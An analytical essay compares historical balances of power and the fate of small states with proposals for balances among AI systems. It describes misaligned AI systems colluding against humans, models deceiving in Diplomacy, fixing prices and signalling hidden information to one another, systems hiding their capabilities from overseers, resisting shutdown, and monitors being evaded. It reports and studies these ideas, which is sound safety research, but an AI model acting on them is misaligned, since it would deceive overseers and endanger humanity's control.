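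Restraint may have depended more on shared moral standards where small states were concerned. All the great powers survived the unification of Italy and Germany, but the smaller states it absorbed did not, and the other great powers accepted their loss surprisingly quickly. Austria soon sought an alliance with Prussia, which had defeated it. An earlier generation of conservatives might have defended the deposed princes more firmly, although many of the princes' subjects wanted unification, which would have made any rescue difficult.

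### The monarchs who divided Poland

The partitions of Poland are harder for Morgenthau's theory to explain, because the rulers responsible belonged to the society he admired. Frederick II of Prussia wrote in French and had published an attack on Machiavelli's political morals. Catherine II of Russia was a German princess who corresponded with Voltaire, and she had once been the lover of the Polish king, Stanisław August. Maria Theresa of Austria had moral objections to the first partition but took a share with about 2.6 million inhabitants, more than Russia and Prussia gained combined.

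Morgenthau answered that the moral consensus prevailed from 1648 to 1772 and from 1815 to 1933, and that in between it was too weak for the balance to restrain its members. But 1772 is the year of the first partition of Poland. If the main evidence that the consensus had weakened is that the monarchs divided Poland, its weakness can't explain why they did so. One would need independent evidence that it had weakened, and Europe's courts were just as aristocratic and as closely related in 1772 as ten years earlier.

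Rulers had also planned partitions when the consensus was supposedly strong. In 1698 and 1700 William III of England and Louis XIV of France agreed, without consulting Spain, on how to divide the Spanish empire after its childless king died. In 1741 France, Bavaria, Saxony and Prussia hoped to share out much of Maria Theresa's inheritance.

The monarchs' code did affect how they treated Poland's king. In January 1797 the three powers agreed to pay his debts and give him a pension. In a secret article, they also agreed never again to use the name "Kingdom of Poland". Stanisław August died in St Petersburg the next year and received a state funeral.

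The second of Morgenthau's periods is also a problem for his argument, because it includes the First World War. The German emperor and the Russian tsar were cousins who exchanged telegrams in English, signed "Willy" and "Nicky", in the last days before their countries went to war. Morgenthau could fairly reply that nationalism had already weakened the old society by 1914, but that would mean the consensus he describes ended well before 1933.

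### Restraint without a common morality

The partitions and the First World War suggest that shared standards were not enough to restrain the powerful. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders disagreed about property, religion, elections and the direction of history, as Morgenthau had feared, but still avoided a direct war, which suggests that shared standards were not always necessary either.

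During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, John F. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. The next year the two governments set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. In 1972 they limited some of their missiles and agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea.

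Fear of nuclear war is the obvious explanation for restraint between rivals who do not share moral standards. Bull thought nuclear deterrence had become an institution separate from the balance of power. As Little explains, deterrence does not need equal arsenals, but each side must believe that the other is willing to retaliate. People with opposite moral views can share this belief about consequences.

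Morgenthau could reply that the balance of power still wasn't restraining anyone, since fear of annihilation had replaced moral limits. His argument would then still apply to rivals without nuclear weapons. But the superpowers also had rules, which they built out of a common interest in staying alive. This fits Bull's minimal society better than Morgenthau's society of gentlemen.

The restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed each other gave weaker countries much less protection. Neither superpower consulted Fidel Castro before settling the Cuban missile crisis, and Turkey's government did not know about Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. In July 1962 fourteen governments, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and North Vietnam, signed an agreement on the neutrality of Laos, but North Vietnam kept troops and supply routes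 there. Between 1964 and 1973 the United States dropped more than 2 million tons of bombs on the country, which had about 3 million people.

### Whose good opinion counted?

Gibbon's distinction between fear and shame helps explain this difference. In the earlier inequality, a great power A takes a weaker state C when the expected harm from letting a rival take it exceeds *k* + *r* × *W*, the net cost of taking C plus the expected cost of a war over it. If *s* is what A would lose in self-respect or reputation, A takes C only when

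*q* × *H* > *k* + *r* × *W* + *s*

When an attack means nuclear war, *W* is so large that *s* hardly matters. When C is weak and nobody is likely to fight for it, *s* may decide the outcome. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent chance of war, the expected harm was 3 and the other costs were 2, so an *s* just above 1 would have saved C.

Shared standards are therefore most needed where the victim is weak. But whether concern for its reputation restrains A depends on whose good opinion it wants. Frederick cared what Austria and Russia thought, and both had taken shares of Poland. A code among the strong can even make it easier to rob others, because it gives them a peaceful way to divide what they take.

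Outside Europe this happened openly. In the model Little draws from Bull's work, the adversarial balance works the same way everywhere, but the associational balance has different rules inside and outside Europe. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on how a power should claim land on the African coast, partly to avoid fighting one another over it. No African ruler took part. Schroeder's battlefield figures cover European wars, so they don't show the harm this restraint did to people beyond the colonial frontier.

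Inside Europe, weak states did somewhat better. *Power politics and small state survival* argues that the balance there let small states survive in historically large numbers, though it was not meant to protect every state. The chapter also points to other "constituent institutions" that shaped the system. If small states survived because of these institutions, they needed to be recognised members of the society that maintained the institutions.

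After 1945 far more weak states gained that recognition. Governments could accept the United Nations Charter's rule against conquest without agreeing about much else, and neither superpower annexed another recognised state during the Cold War. Small states could also vote in the General Assembly to condemn an offender. When the United States invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada in 1983 and removed its government, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. President Ronald Reagan dismissed the vote, saying it hadn't upset his breakfast. American combat troops left in December, and Grenada elected a new government a year later.

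## Would a balance among AI systems protect anyone outside it?

A great power may spare a weak state to protect its reputation, but nobody knows whether a powerful AI system would care about its reputation. People who hope that several AI systems would be safer for humans than one therefore rely mostly on rivalry between the systems, though they do not all have the same rivals in mind.

### Three kinds of AI balance

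In a balance among states armed with AI, governments are still the powers, and AI adds to their strength as navies once did. Countries without advanced AI could be bystanders. In a balance among companies' AI systems, people at several firms direct the systems, and laws and customers limit what each firm can do. In a balance among independent AI systems, the systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer overrule them, so all of humanity might be outside the balance.

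*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a balance among states. It argues that if only one state had superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, that state might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Its rivals would therefore try to wreck the project before it succeeded. They could blackmail insiders into tampering with the AI's training, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend, so a government that tried for a monopoly could expect to lose its investment. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

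This balance is meant to preserve the great powers, but outsiders would benefit too, because the threat of sabotage might delay a government's loss of control over a superintelligence, and that disaster would spread beyond its borders. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and to allow inspections, so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. But a country that can't sabotage anyone's project has little say over which projects are acceptable. Nuclear deterrence didn't stop the superpowers from coercing weaker countries, and there is no obvious reason why deterrence by sabotage would.

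### The case for several systems

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem* (2023), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider independent AI systems that seek power. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humans might also form coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do.

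Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a balance to preserve several AI systems and probably humans. They worry most that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between the systems, as Persians were in the First World War. They think several systems are safer than one only if such wars are rare.

The example depends on the systems' chances of being aligned being independent. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88 per cent, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12. If the systems are so alike that either all of them are aligned or none are, the chance is only 10 per cent. This is a serious problem, because companies train their systems by similar methods on similar data. Even when a few systems are aligned, they may be too weak to protect anyone.

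The paper also asks whether a balance would form at all. The first system to become powerful has a reason to disable later ones before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if

*attack time* < *lag* + *defence time*

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. Allowing for some uncertainty about each figure, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that one system takes over at about 0.3 per cent. If the lag is about 60 days and an attack takes only 6, a takeover is almost certain.

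Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, proposes a broader balance among many people, institutions and AI systems. The AI systems would at first be ones that people direct, and later also ones with goals of their own. The chapter describes civilisation as a framework in which specialists with different goals make requests of one another and cooperate only when each side benefits. A participant that is small relative to the whole has a reason to uphold the framework, because it needs what the others can do. The chapter's model is the United States Constitution, which sets institutions against one another so that none can become a tyrant.

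According to the chapter, everyone can expect to gain from such a framework, but its example, the US Constitution, is less encouraging for outsiders. The Constitution of 1787 carefully divided power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states, but left hundreds of thousands of people enslaved. Its checks worked tolerably well for people with votes and legal rights. Enslaved people had neither, and slavery lasted until 1865.

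*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from the same institute, makes the more modest claim that futures with many AI systems deserve more attention. It warns that a single AI project could impose its values permanently, that one mistake by that project could be catastrophic, and that rivals might start a war to stop it. The paper acknowledges that spreading powerful AI widely could let many more people build biological weapons.

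Two years before his paper on states, Hendrycks proposed a different arrangement in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Cooperating AI systems would band together, with human help, against any system that tries to dominate. He calls this group a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and compares it to early human groups that united against bullies. Its members would have different goals, and people would have to keep some control over them.

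Like a traditional balance of power, this arrangement fails if one member is stronger than all the rest combined, as Hendrycks acknowledges. He adds that collusion against humans would be catastrophic. To prevent it, he wants AI systems to depend on people, as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other. But he concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AI, and that competition would favour systems that could do without us. So although the Leviathan should protect its members from one another, it protects humans only as long as AI systems depend on them.

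### Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In one ending, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems reach a deal and merge their aims in a joint successor. The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a reply in July 2025, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted to comment on it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

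Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can cure ageing by 2029, he argues, it can also protect buildings from germs. Better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about software with almost no security flaws and personal AI assistants that warn their owners about manipulation.

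These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not attack if the attack could easily fail. In the terms used earlier for buffer states, Buterin wants to raise *k*, the net cost of conquest, for every possible victim. He also wants the technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, mostly among AI systems that work for particular people, cities and countries. Of all the hopeful proposals, his comes closest to protecting people whom no great power needs, because a defence such as an air filter works even if nobody else has a reason to protect its owner.

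Kokotajlo agrees that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. His main objection is that by the time defences have to be built, the best engineers would be the misaligned systems. They could work on some defensive projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks people could catch this by asking human experts to list the most promising projects and comparing that list with the systems' own. This would work only while the experts could still judge which projects were promising.

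### Would the systems side with one another?

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, denies that humans could play superintelligent systems off against one another at all. He imagines 20 of them with different goals, and expects the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Two systems with incompatible goals can both do better by dividing what they want than by fighting over it.
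2. A division requires trust, which superintelligent systems could get by examining each other's code and working out what the other will do.
3. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, and nobody can check a human's intentions in the same way.
4. So the systems can make binding agreements with one another that humans cannot join.

Suppose people ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving the checker half the universe if the checker approves a dangerous design. Yudkowsky thinks a group of sufficiently intelligent systems could probably behave like a single agent. On his view, the balance would preserve the AI systems, but humans would face something very like a hegemon.

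Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, finds that argument plausible but unnecessary. He thinks the powerful usually combine against the weak, even without any loyalty to one another, because they can negotiate with one another faster. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two industrial nations against each other, though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe. The tribe makes one nation a good offer. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations talk many times, each using the offer as a bargaining chip, and the other nation makes a better offer that the tribe never hears about.

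One reader of the post replied that the colonial powers mostly raced and fought one another, and that some Native American peoples did much better than others, apparently in part because of the allies they chose. This is a fair correction, but rivalry between colonial powers did not always protect the people around them. Britain and France were rivals in West Africa and still partitioned Borgu between them.

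The same reader made a better point about alignment. If some systems are at least partly aligned, they have a natural reason to form a coalition around what they share, including some concern for people. Ruthenis replied that he had been answering people who hope to control systems that are all misaligned. His argument is much weaker when some of the systems are at least partly aligned.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests another possible protection. One AI might stop another from exterminating humans because it expects its rival to gain more from their extinction. A. J. P. Taylor explained the survival of Europe's small states in much the same way. But this protection fails if the rivals agree to equal shares, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned it.

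### Could humans outbid the plotters?

Rival AI systems might also inform on one another. Davidson points out that a plot among several systems fails if one of them tells people about it, and that people can offer a reward for doing so. People's promises may even be more credible than the plotters' promises to one another, because people have courts and a long habit of keeping contracts, while the plotters plan to break the law and deceive everyone.

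Suppose three AI systems consider seizing the world's resources and dividing them equally. Each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plot will work and the others will keep their word, and expects to get nothing otherwise. Its expected share is 20 per cent. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humans will honour a reward, humans must offer it more than 22 per cent of everything for the reward to be worth more than the plot. Lukas Finnveden, who argued with Davidson in the comments, doubts that people would credibly offer so much.

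Humans could win over a less greedy system with a much smaller offer. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's resources would satisfy it 80 per cent as well as a third of them would. The plot is then worth 0.6 to it, and an offer of 1 per cent is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so it should inform on the others. Whether humans can break up a plot may therefore depend on whether the systems want as much as possible or would be satisfied with a small share.

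Ruthenis also commented on Buterin's essay, objecting that no such bargain could bind a superintelligence, because people could not verify that it was keeping its side and it could betray them once it no longer needed them. The buffer state faces the same commitment problem, although two rival states at least understand each other's weapons.

AI systems plotting a takeover together have a commitment problem of their own, since whichever comes out strongest could rob the rest. Finnveden expects them to make sure each keeps some bargaining power afterwards. Yudkowsky expects them to solve the problem by reading each other's code, but that ability lies in the future. The same essay says that nobody understands what goes on inside present systems, and there is no sign that the systems can read one another much better. The Foresight Institute has hopes for a similar technology. *Multipolar AI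 is Underrated* suggests that personal AI assistants able to inspect each other's code could make agreements that people now find too risky, even between governments. If this worked, independent AI systems could use the same technique against us.

Systems can already collude in cruder ways. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI recognised this as a warning. The researchers had set up the situation, so the experiment shows that systems can signal to each other in this way, but not that they tend to.

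Engineers could make plots harder by giving each system short, separate tasks and erasing its memory after each one, as another of Ruthenis's readers proposed. The system then could not tell who was asking or whether anyone was watching. This is a sensible precaution for a company that controls its systems, but it makes them harder to sell, because customers want AI agents that can work for hours and remember what they have done.

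### How close are the leading models?

The best public models are very close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, 5 points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had reported in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so 5 points is about four months of progress. About a week after the Brief, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

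Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, trailed the best closed public models by about three months. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. This supports Buterin's case, since a small country or a hospital could run a fairly strong model without asking a great power's permission.

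Kokotajlo wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be that close now, but the same lead may represent much more progress later. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, at which a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo's optimism also depends on at least one of the close competitors being aligned, and he fears that the work needed to align a system would delay its developer by more than three months.

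Similar test scores also don't mean equal power. A side with more chips can run more copies of its models, and chips are very unevenly distributed. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The scores also leave out unreleased models. They describe products that companies own and can switch off, so they are evidence about the balance among companies, and only indirectly about any future balance among independent systems.

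### What do models do to weaker players?

The board game *Diplomacy* is the closest thing to a laboratory for the balance of power. Seven players each control one of Europe's great powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The map has 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins.

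In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in 40 online games against people who did not know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Meta had trained it to send messages that matched its plans, but it could change its plans. Hendrycks describes it as cooperating with a human player and then backstabbing them. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. Burke feared this sort of deal between two powers at a third party's expense. But Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero won mainly through better moves and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

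Cicero was built for Diplomacy, but Alex Duffy of the media company Every tested 18 general-purpose language models, seven at a time, in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025). OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving the others. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, and o3 organised a coalition to stop it. It brought in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition held Gemini back, but o3 then eliminated Claude and won the game. Balancing against the leader did not protect Claude or prevent another player from dominating.

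Business simulations give some evidence of collusion among AI systems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed those prices. Customers, who had no part in the simulation, would have paid the higher prices.

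In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported a similar result in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*. Models ran rival vending machines in a simulation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices. When one of them ran short of stock, Opus sold it chocolate bars at a mark-up of about 75 per cent. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and some of its messages suggested it knew the business was not real.

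These results show that models can form coalitions, break promises and exploit a competitor in trouble when their instructions reward it. They are much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had goals of its own, because a model that betrays an ally in *Diplomacy* is playing the game properly, as a human champion would. Models also behave differently under different rules. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi and colleagues let players score points by disbanding their forces, and language models achieved a good deal of peaceful prosperity, though an aggressive player could exploit them.

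The games also provide very little evidence about bystanders. Twelve of the supply centres in *Diplomacy* are in places such as Belgium, Serbia and Norway, which have no player to negotiate or fight for them. The great powers usually divide them within the first few turns, and a player who left them alone would fall behind. Switzerland is safe only because the rules don't let anyone enter it.

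## Which kind of actor would humans be in a balance among AI systems?

Humans start out better placed than Belgium in *Diplomacy*, which has nobody to negotiate or fight for it. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and humans own all the computers. Humans also train the systems and can switch them off. This makes humans the principals, the parties the systems are supposed to act for, whereas no small state was ever the principal of the great powers around it.

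The comparison with small states is useful only if AI systems come to pursue goals of their own and people can no longer overrule them. Even then, rivalry among the systems would not determine what happens to humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans. He imagines many misaligned systems of similar ability competing and cooperating in complicated ways, and thinks "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out".

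That depends on what humans still have by then.

| Position | What humans would need | Do they have it in 2026? | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | Enough force or resources that every AI system must reckon with them | Yes | Systems that people can't switch off or seriously damage |
| Essential lesser power | Enough strength to decide a contest between AI systems | Yes, and far more | One system pulling ahead of its rival by more than human strength |
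| Guaranteed neutral | Rival guarantors and a boundary they all recognise | No, but human governments still enforce the law | Guarantors that agree to ignore the boundary |
| Courted client | Something several systems want, and the freedom to refuse it | Yes: chips, electricity, labour and legal permission | Factories and robots that run without people |
| Buffer or prize | A high cost to any system that seizes what humans own | Yes | A deal to divide it, or a merger of the rivals |
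| Bystander | Systems that care about people or don't want what they have | Uncertain | Competition that favours systems which keep more for themselves |

### Humans as a great power

Human governments control every army, and people run the power stations and chip factories. An AI system that fought all of them today would soon lose the electricity it runs on.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long such advantages would last. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that care nothing for humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

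*n* < *d* + *f*

where *n* is the share of all resources humans need for that, *d* is the share of AI output that depends on human help, and *f* is the share that humans could destroy if negotiations failed.

Suppose *n* is 20 per cent, AI systems no longer need human help, and humans could destroy 30 units of output. If the systems can produce 100 units, *f* is 30 per cent and an acceptable deal is still possible. If they can produce 1,000 units, *f* is 3 per cent and humans would no longer be a great power, even though they could still destroy 30 units.

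The damage humans can do might not stay fixed, though. Someone who can cut the power to a small data centre can often cut it to a large one, so *f* might not fall as AI output grows. It would fall if the systems spread across many sites or built their own power supplies. Carlsmith mentions a system with so many backup copies that removing them all would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

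A threat of force also gives AI systems a reason to disarm the people making it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that peace is stable between two parties that can each destroy the other, but not once one of them can win with high certainty. The ability to switch AI systems off is especially hard to bargain over, because a system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans can then ask for more. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) compares such bargains to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground becomes stronger.

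Avoiding war would not secure the human position either. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both can gain by sharing the 20 per cent that war would destroy. If the human chance of winning fell to 5 per cent, humans could expect only 4 per cent from a war and the AI systems 76 per cent. A deal that gave humans 10 per cent would then leave both sides better off than fighting, even though humans, who own nearly everything now, would give up most of it.

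### Could humans tip a contest between two AI systems?

People who could not defeat any advanced system might still be essential, because their support could decide which of two systems wins.

Suppose systems A and B have strengths of 48 and 47, and humans have 5. Either system can beat the other with human help. If both systems become ten times stronger while humans stay the same, A has 480, and B and the humans together have 475. Humans no longer affect the result, although they are no weaker than before and A has the same percentage lead over B. With two systems, humans are essential only while the gap between the systems is smaller than human strength, so as the systems become stronger, they have to be more evenly matched for humans to remain essential.

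Humans would also need to know roughly how strong each system was, which Mohseni shows may be difficult. If people would halt a system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system does better by hiding its ability, provided that it loses little by hiding and is unlikely to be caught. This applies even to a system that shares human values, so people could not tell which side to support just from learning that a system had hidden its strength.

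The winner might have no use for its human allies after the contest, much as Japan had no use for an independent Korea once it had beaten its rivals. The suggestion is more promising if one of the two systems is aligned and people can tell which, because that system would have a reason to look after them once it had won. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats playing systems against one another as possible but hard to model, and warns that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the arrangement.

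### Who would guarantee human neutrality?

Humans might instead try to stay out of the systems' conflicts under a guarantee. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, hopes for similar protection from the law. If everyone accepts the same laws, humans could live on income from what they own, as retired people do.

Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce those laws after humans have lost their leverage. If another AI system enforces them, its concern for humans matters, and if each system restrains itself, that restraint is a form of alignment. This reply may be too quick, because guarantors don't have to care about the party they protect. Britain defended Belgium largely because of Belgium's coast. AI systems might uphold human property rights because breaking them would make their own property less secure. But they could also treat human property as a separate case, as European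 governments did with African land while respecting one another's claims to it.

Neutrality also needs a boundary that everyone can recognise. Goldstein argues that states have kept wars limited by relying on features they share, such as coastlines, cities and civilians. AI systems may have none of these, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's cities. He suggests giving AI systems some territory. This might create a border, but the systems would still have to want little from the human side. Belgium, for example, was in much more danger once the German army needed a way around the French forts.

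### Trade and legal rights

Humans today have what a courted client needs, but Salib and Goldstein think present law makes it hard for humans to bargain peacefully with AI systems that have their own goals. An owner has good reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, so the system has good reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

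Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to punish the winner. But ordinary contracts are small enough to enforce, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If every such deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than a successful attack.

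They would not give the systems every right that humans have. They think rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement would make humans less safe, because the systems could use those rights to gain strength quickly or in secret.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how long both sides expect to keep trading. If trade has a chance *t* of ending after each deal, deals worth 3 have an expected total of 3 divided by *t*, which is more than 5,000 only if *t* is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just require more deals, but if either side discounts them heavily enough, no number of deals worth 3 will total more than 5,000 in present value. A system that expects its owner to replace it next year, or expects to manage without humans soon, has little reason to wait for later deals.

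Human work must also remain worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep it worth buying even if AI systems became better at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI system whose goal is to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power to find primes.

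This works if the system is short of chips, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses up some of the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

Mohseni raises another problem. Comparative advantage shows that humans can add something, but what they add must be worth more than the resources they need. Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, but only up to *d*, which falls to zero as the systems become independent.

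The people selling their help must also be hard to replace. If several groups offer the same thing, AI systems can make them compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, has far more bargaining power than a million people who could each look after a server. Mohseni concludes that a small group controlling something the systems can't get elsewhere might do well long after everyone else had lost out. The rest of humanity would then depend on that group's goodwill, as Zaireans depended on Mobutu's.

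AI companies are also trying to build systems that can do whatever people do. Bengio and colleagues therefore think AI systems would be more like an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same place in the environment and often drives them into a smaller role or out altogether. They doubt that humans and AI systems would be like predator and prey, which can coexist because the predator needs its prey.

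Others compare humans to orangutans, which can do some things that people can't but gain nothing from human trade and have suffered as human society has grown. But humans, unlike orangutans, can explain what they want, compare offers, make contracts and go to court. Even so, a much cleverer partner could offer them deals that they would accept and later regret. Protecting people from such deals would require knowing what is really good for them, which is a large part of the alignment problem that trade was supposed to avoid.

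### Humans as a buffer, a prize or a bystander

Humans would face the danger that Fazal describes for buffer states if they still owned most of the world's chips when AI systems became independent. Each system might seize the chips to keep a rival from getting them.

*The Many Kings Problem*, a self-published 2026 essay by Song, is more hopeful. Song argues that differently built systems would never agree on which of them has final authority, and so could not agree to get rid of humans. But one system could act without the others' consent, as Prussia did when it seized Silesia in 1740. Rivals can also divide the gains without settling who is in charge, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned the country. Song concedes that merging AI systems, or copying one into another, could be an easy way to end their disagreements.

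Once AI systems neither need humans nor fear them, humans are bystanders. Mohseni gives two examples of what can happen to a partner that is no longer needed. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which help supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do the work it had needed them for.

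Bystanders are not always harmed. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep what they have if AI systems could get everything they wanted without taking it from them. But AI systems could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. A tiny share of an enormous AI economy's output might be enough to support everyone, but a system that cared nothing for people and always wanted more would still count that share as a loss. Carlsmith calls the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most economic and scientific growth.

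### How far does the comparison with small states hold?

A small state has the same kinds of strength as a great power, but less of each. Finland could buy modern weapons, train an army and eventually join NATO. Humans can't copy themselves or think thousands of times faster, but they can use AI systems that they still control. Carlsmith expects people to have such defences, including narrow systems and others that behave as intended. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would estimate how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm. People could then block actions above a chosen level of risk. Using such tools resembles buying a great power's weapons, and they protect people only if they keep up with the systems they are meant to check.

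Populations have often outlived their states because conquerors had a use for them. Prussia wanted taxpayers and soldiers from the lands it annexed, and most Poles survived the partitions. An AI system that needed no human labour would have no such reason to keep people alive. The worst that could happen to humans is therefore worse than state death.

The balance could also change much faster than it did in ancient China, where Qin took 135 years to conquer its rivals after its reforms began, giving them many chances to respond. Goldstein notes that AI abilities sometimes improve suddenly, and that systems may increasingly improve themselves. People who expect to be much weaker next year have a reason to attack now, and systems that foresee this have a reason to strike first. His argument applies to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If they became vastly stronger, he thinks models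 of bargaining would apply to humans no better than they apply to ants that people step on.

Humans are worse off than small states in all these ways, but they have an advantage that no small state had. People choose how to train AI systems and can try to shape what those systems value, as Belgium could not do with Germans. Carlsmith makes a similar point against comparing humans to chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that whether human control over training will be enough to get the results people want is a separate question.

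How much a system must care about humans to leave them the resources they need may depend on how much it could do with those resources. Suppose humans need a tenth of everything, and having it is worth 1 unit to them. If a system could produce 10 units towards its own goal with all the world's resources, it gives up 1 by leaving humans their tenth. In Mohseni's model, it will do this only if it gives human welfare at least as much weight as its own goal. If it could produce 1,000 units, it gives up 100, and must put at least 99 per cent of the weight on human welfare. A system with a limited goal would need to care much less about people, because beyond some point it would have no use for more resources.

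Competition could also undo good training. Suppose aligned systems leave a tenth of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to multiply. Monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a misaligned system, and take 30 per cent of its resources when they do. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, which is more than the tenth that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems die out. If the chance of catching them falls to 25 per cent, the penalty is only 7.5 per cent and they spread. They can also spread at the original 50 per cent if the monitors come from the same population and misaligned monitors report nothing, because the expected penalty drops below 10 per cent once more than a third of the systems are misaligned.

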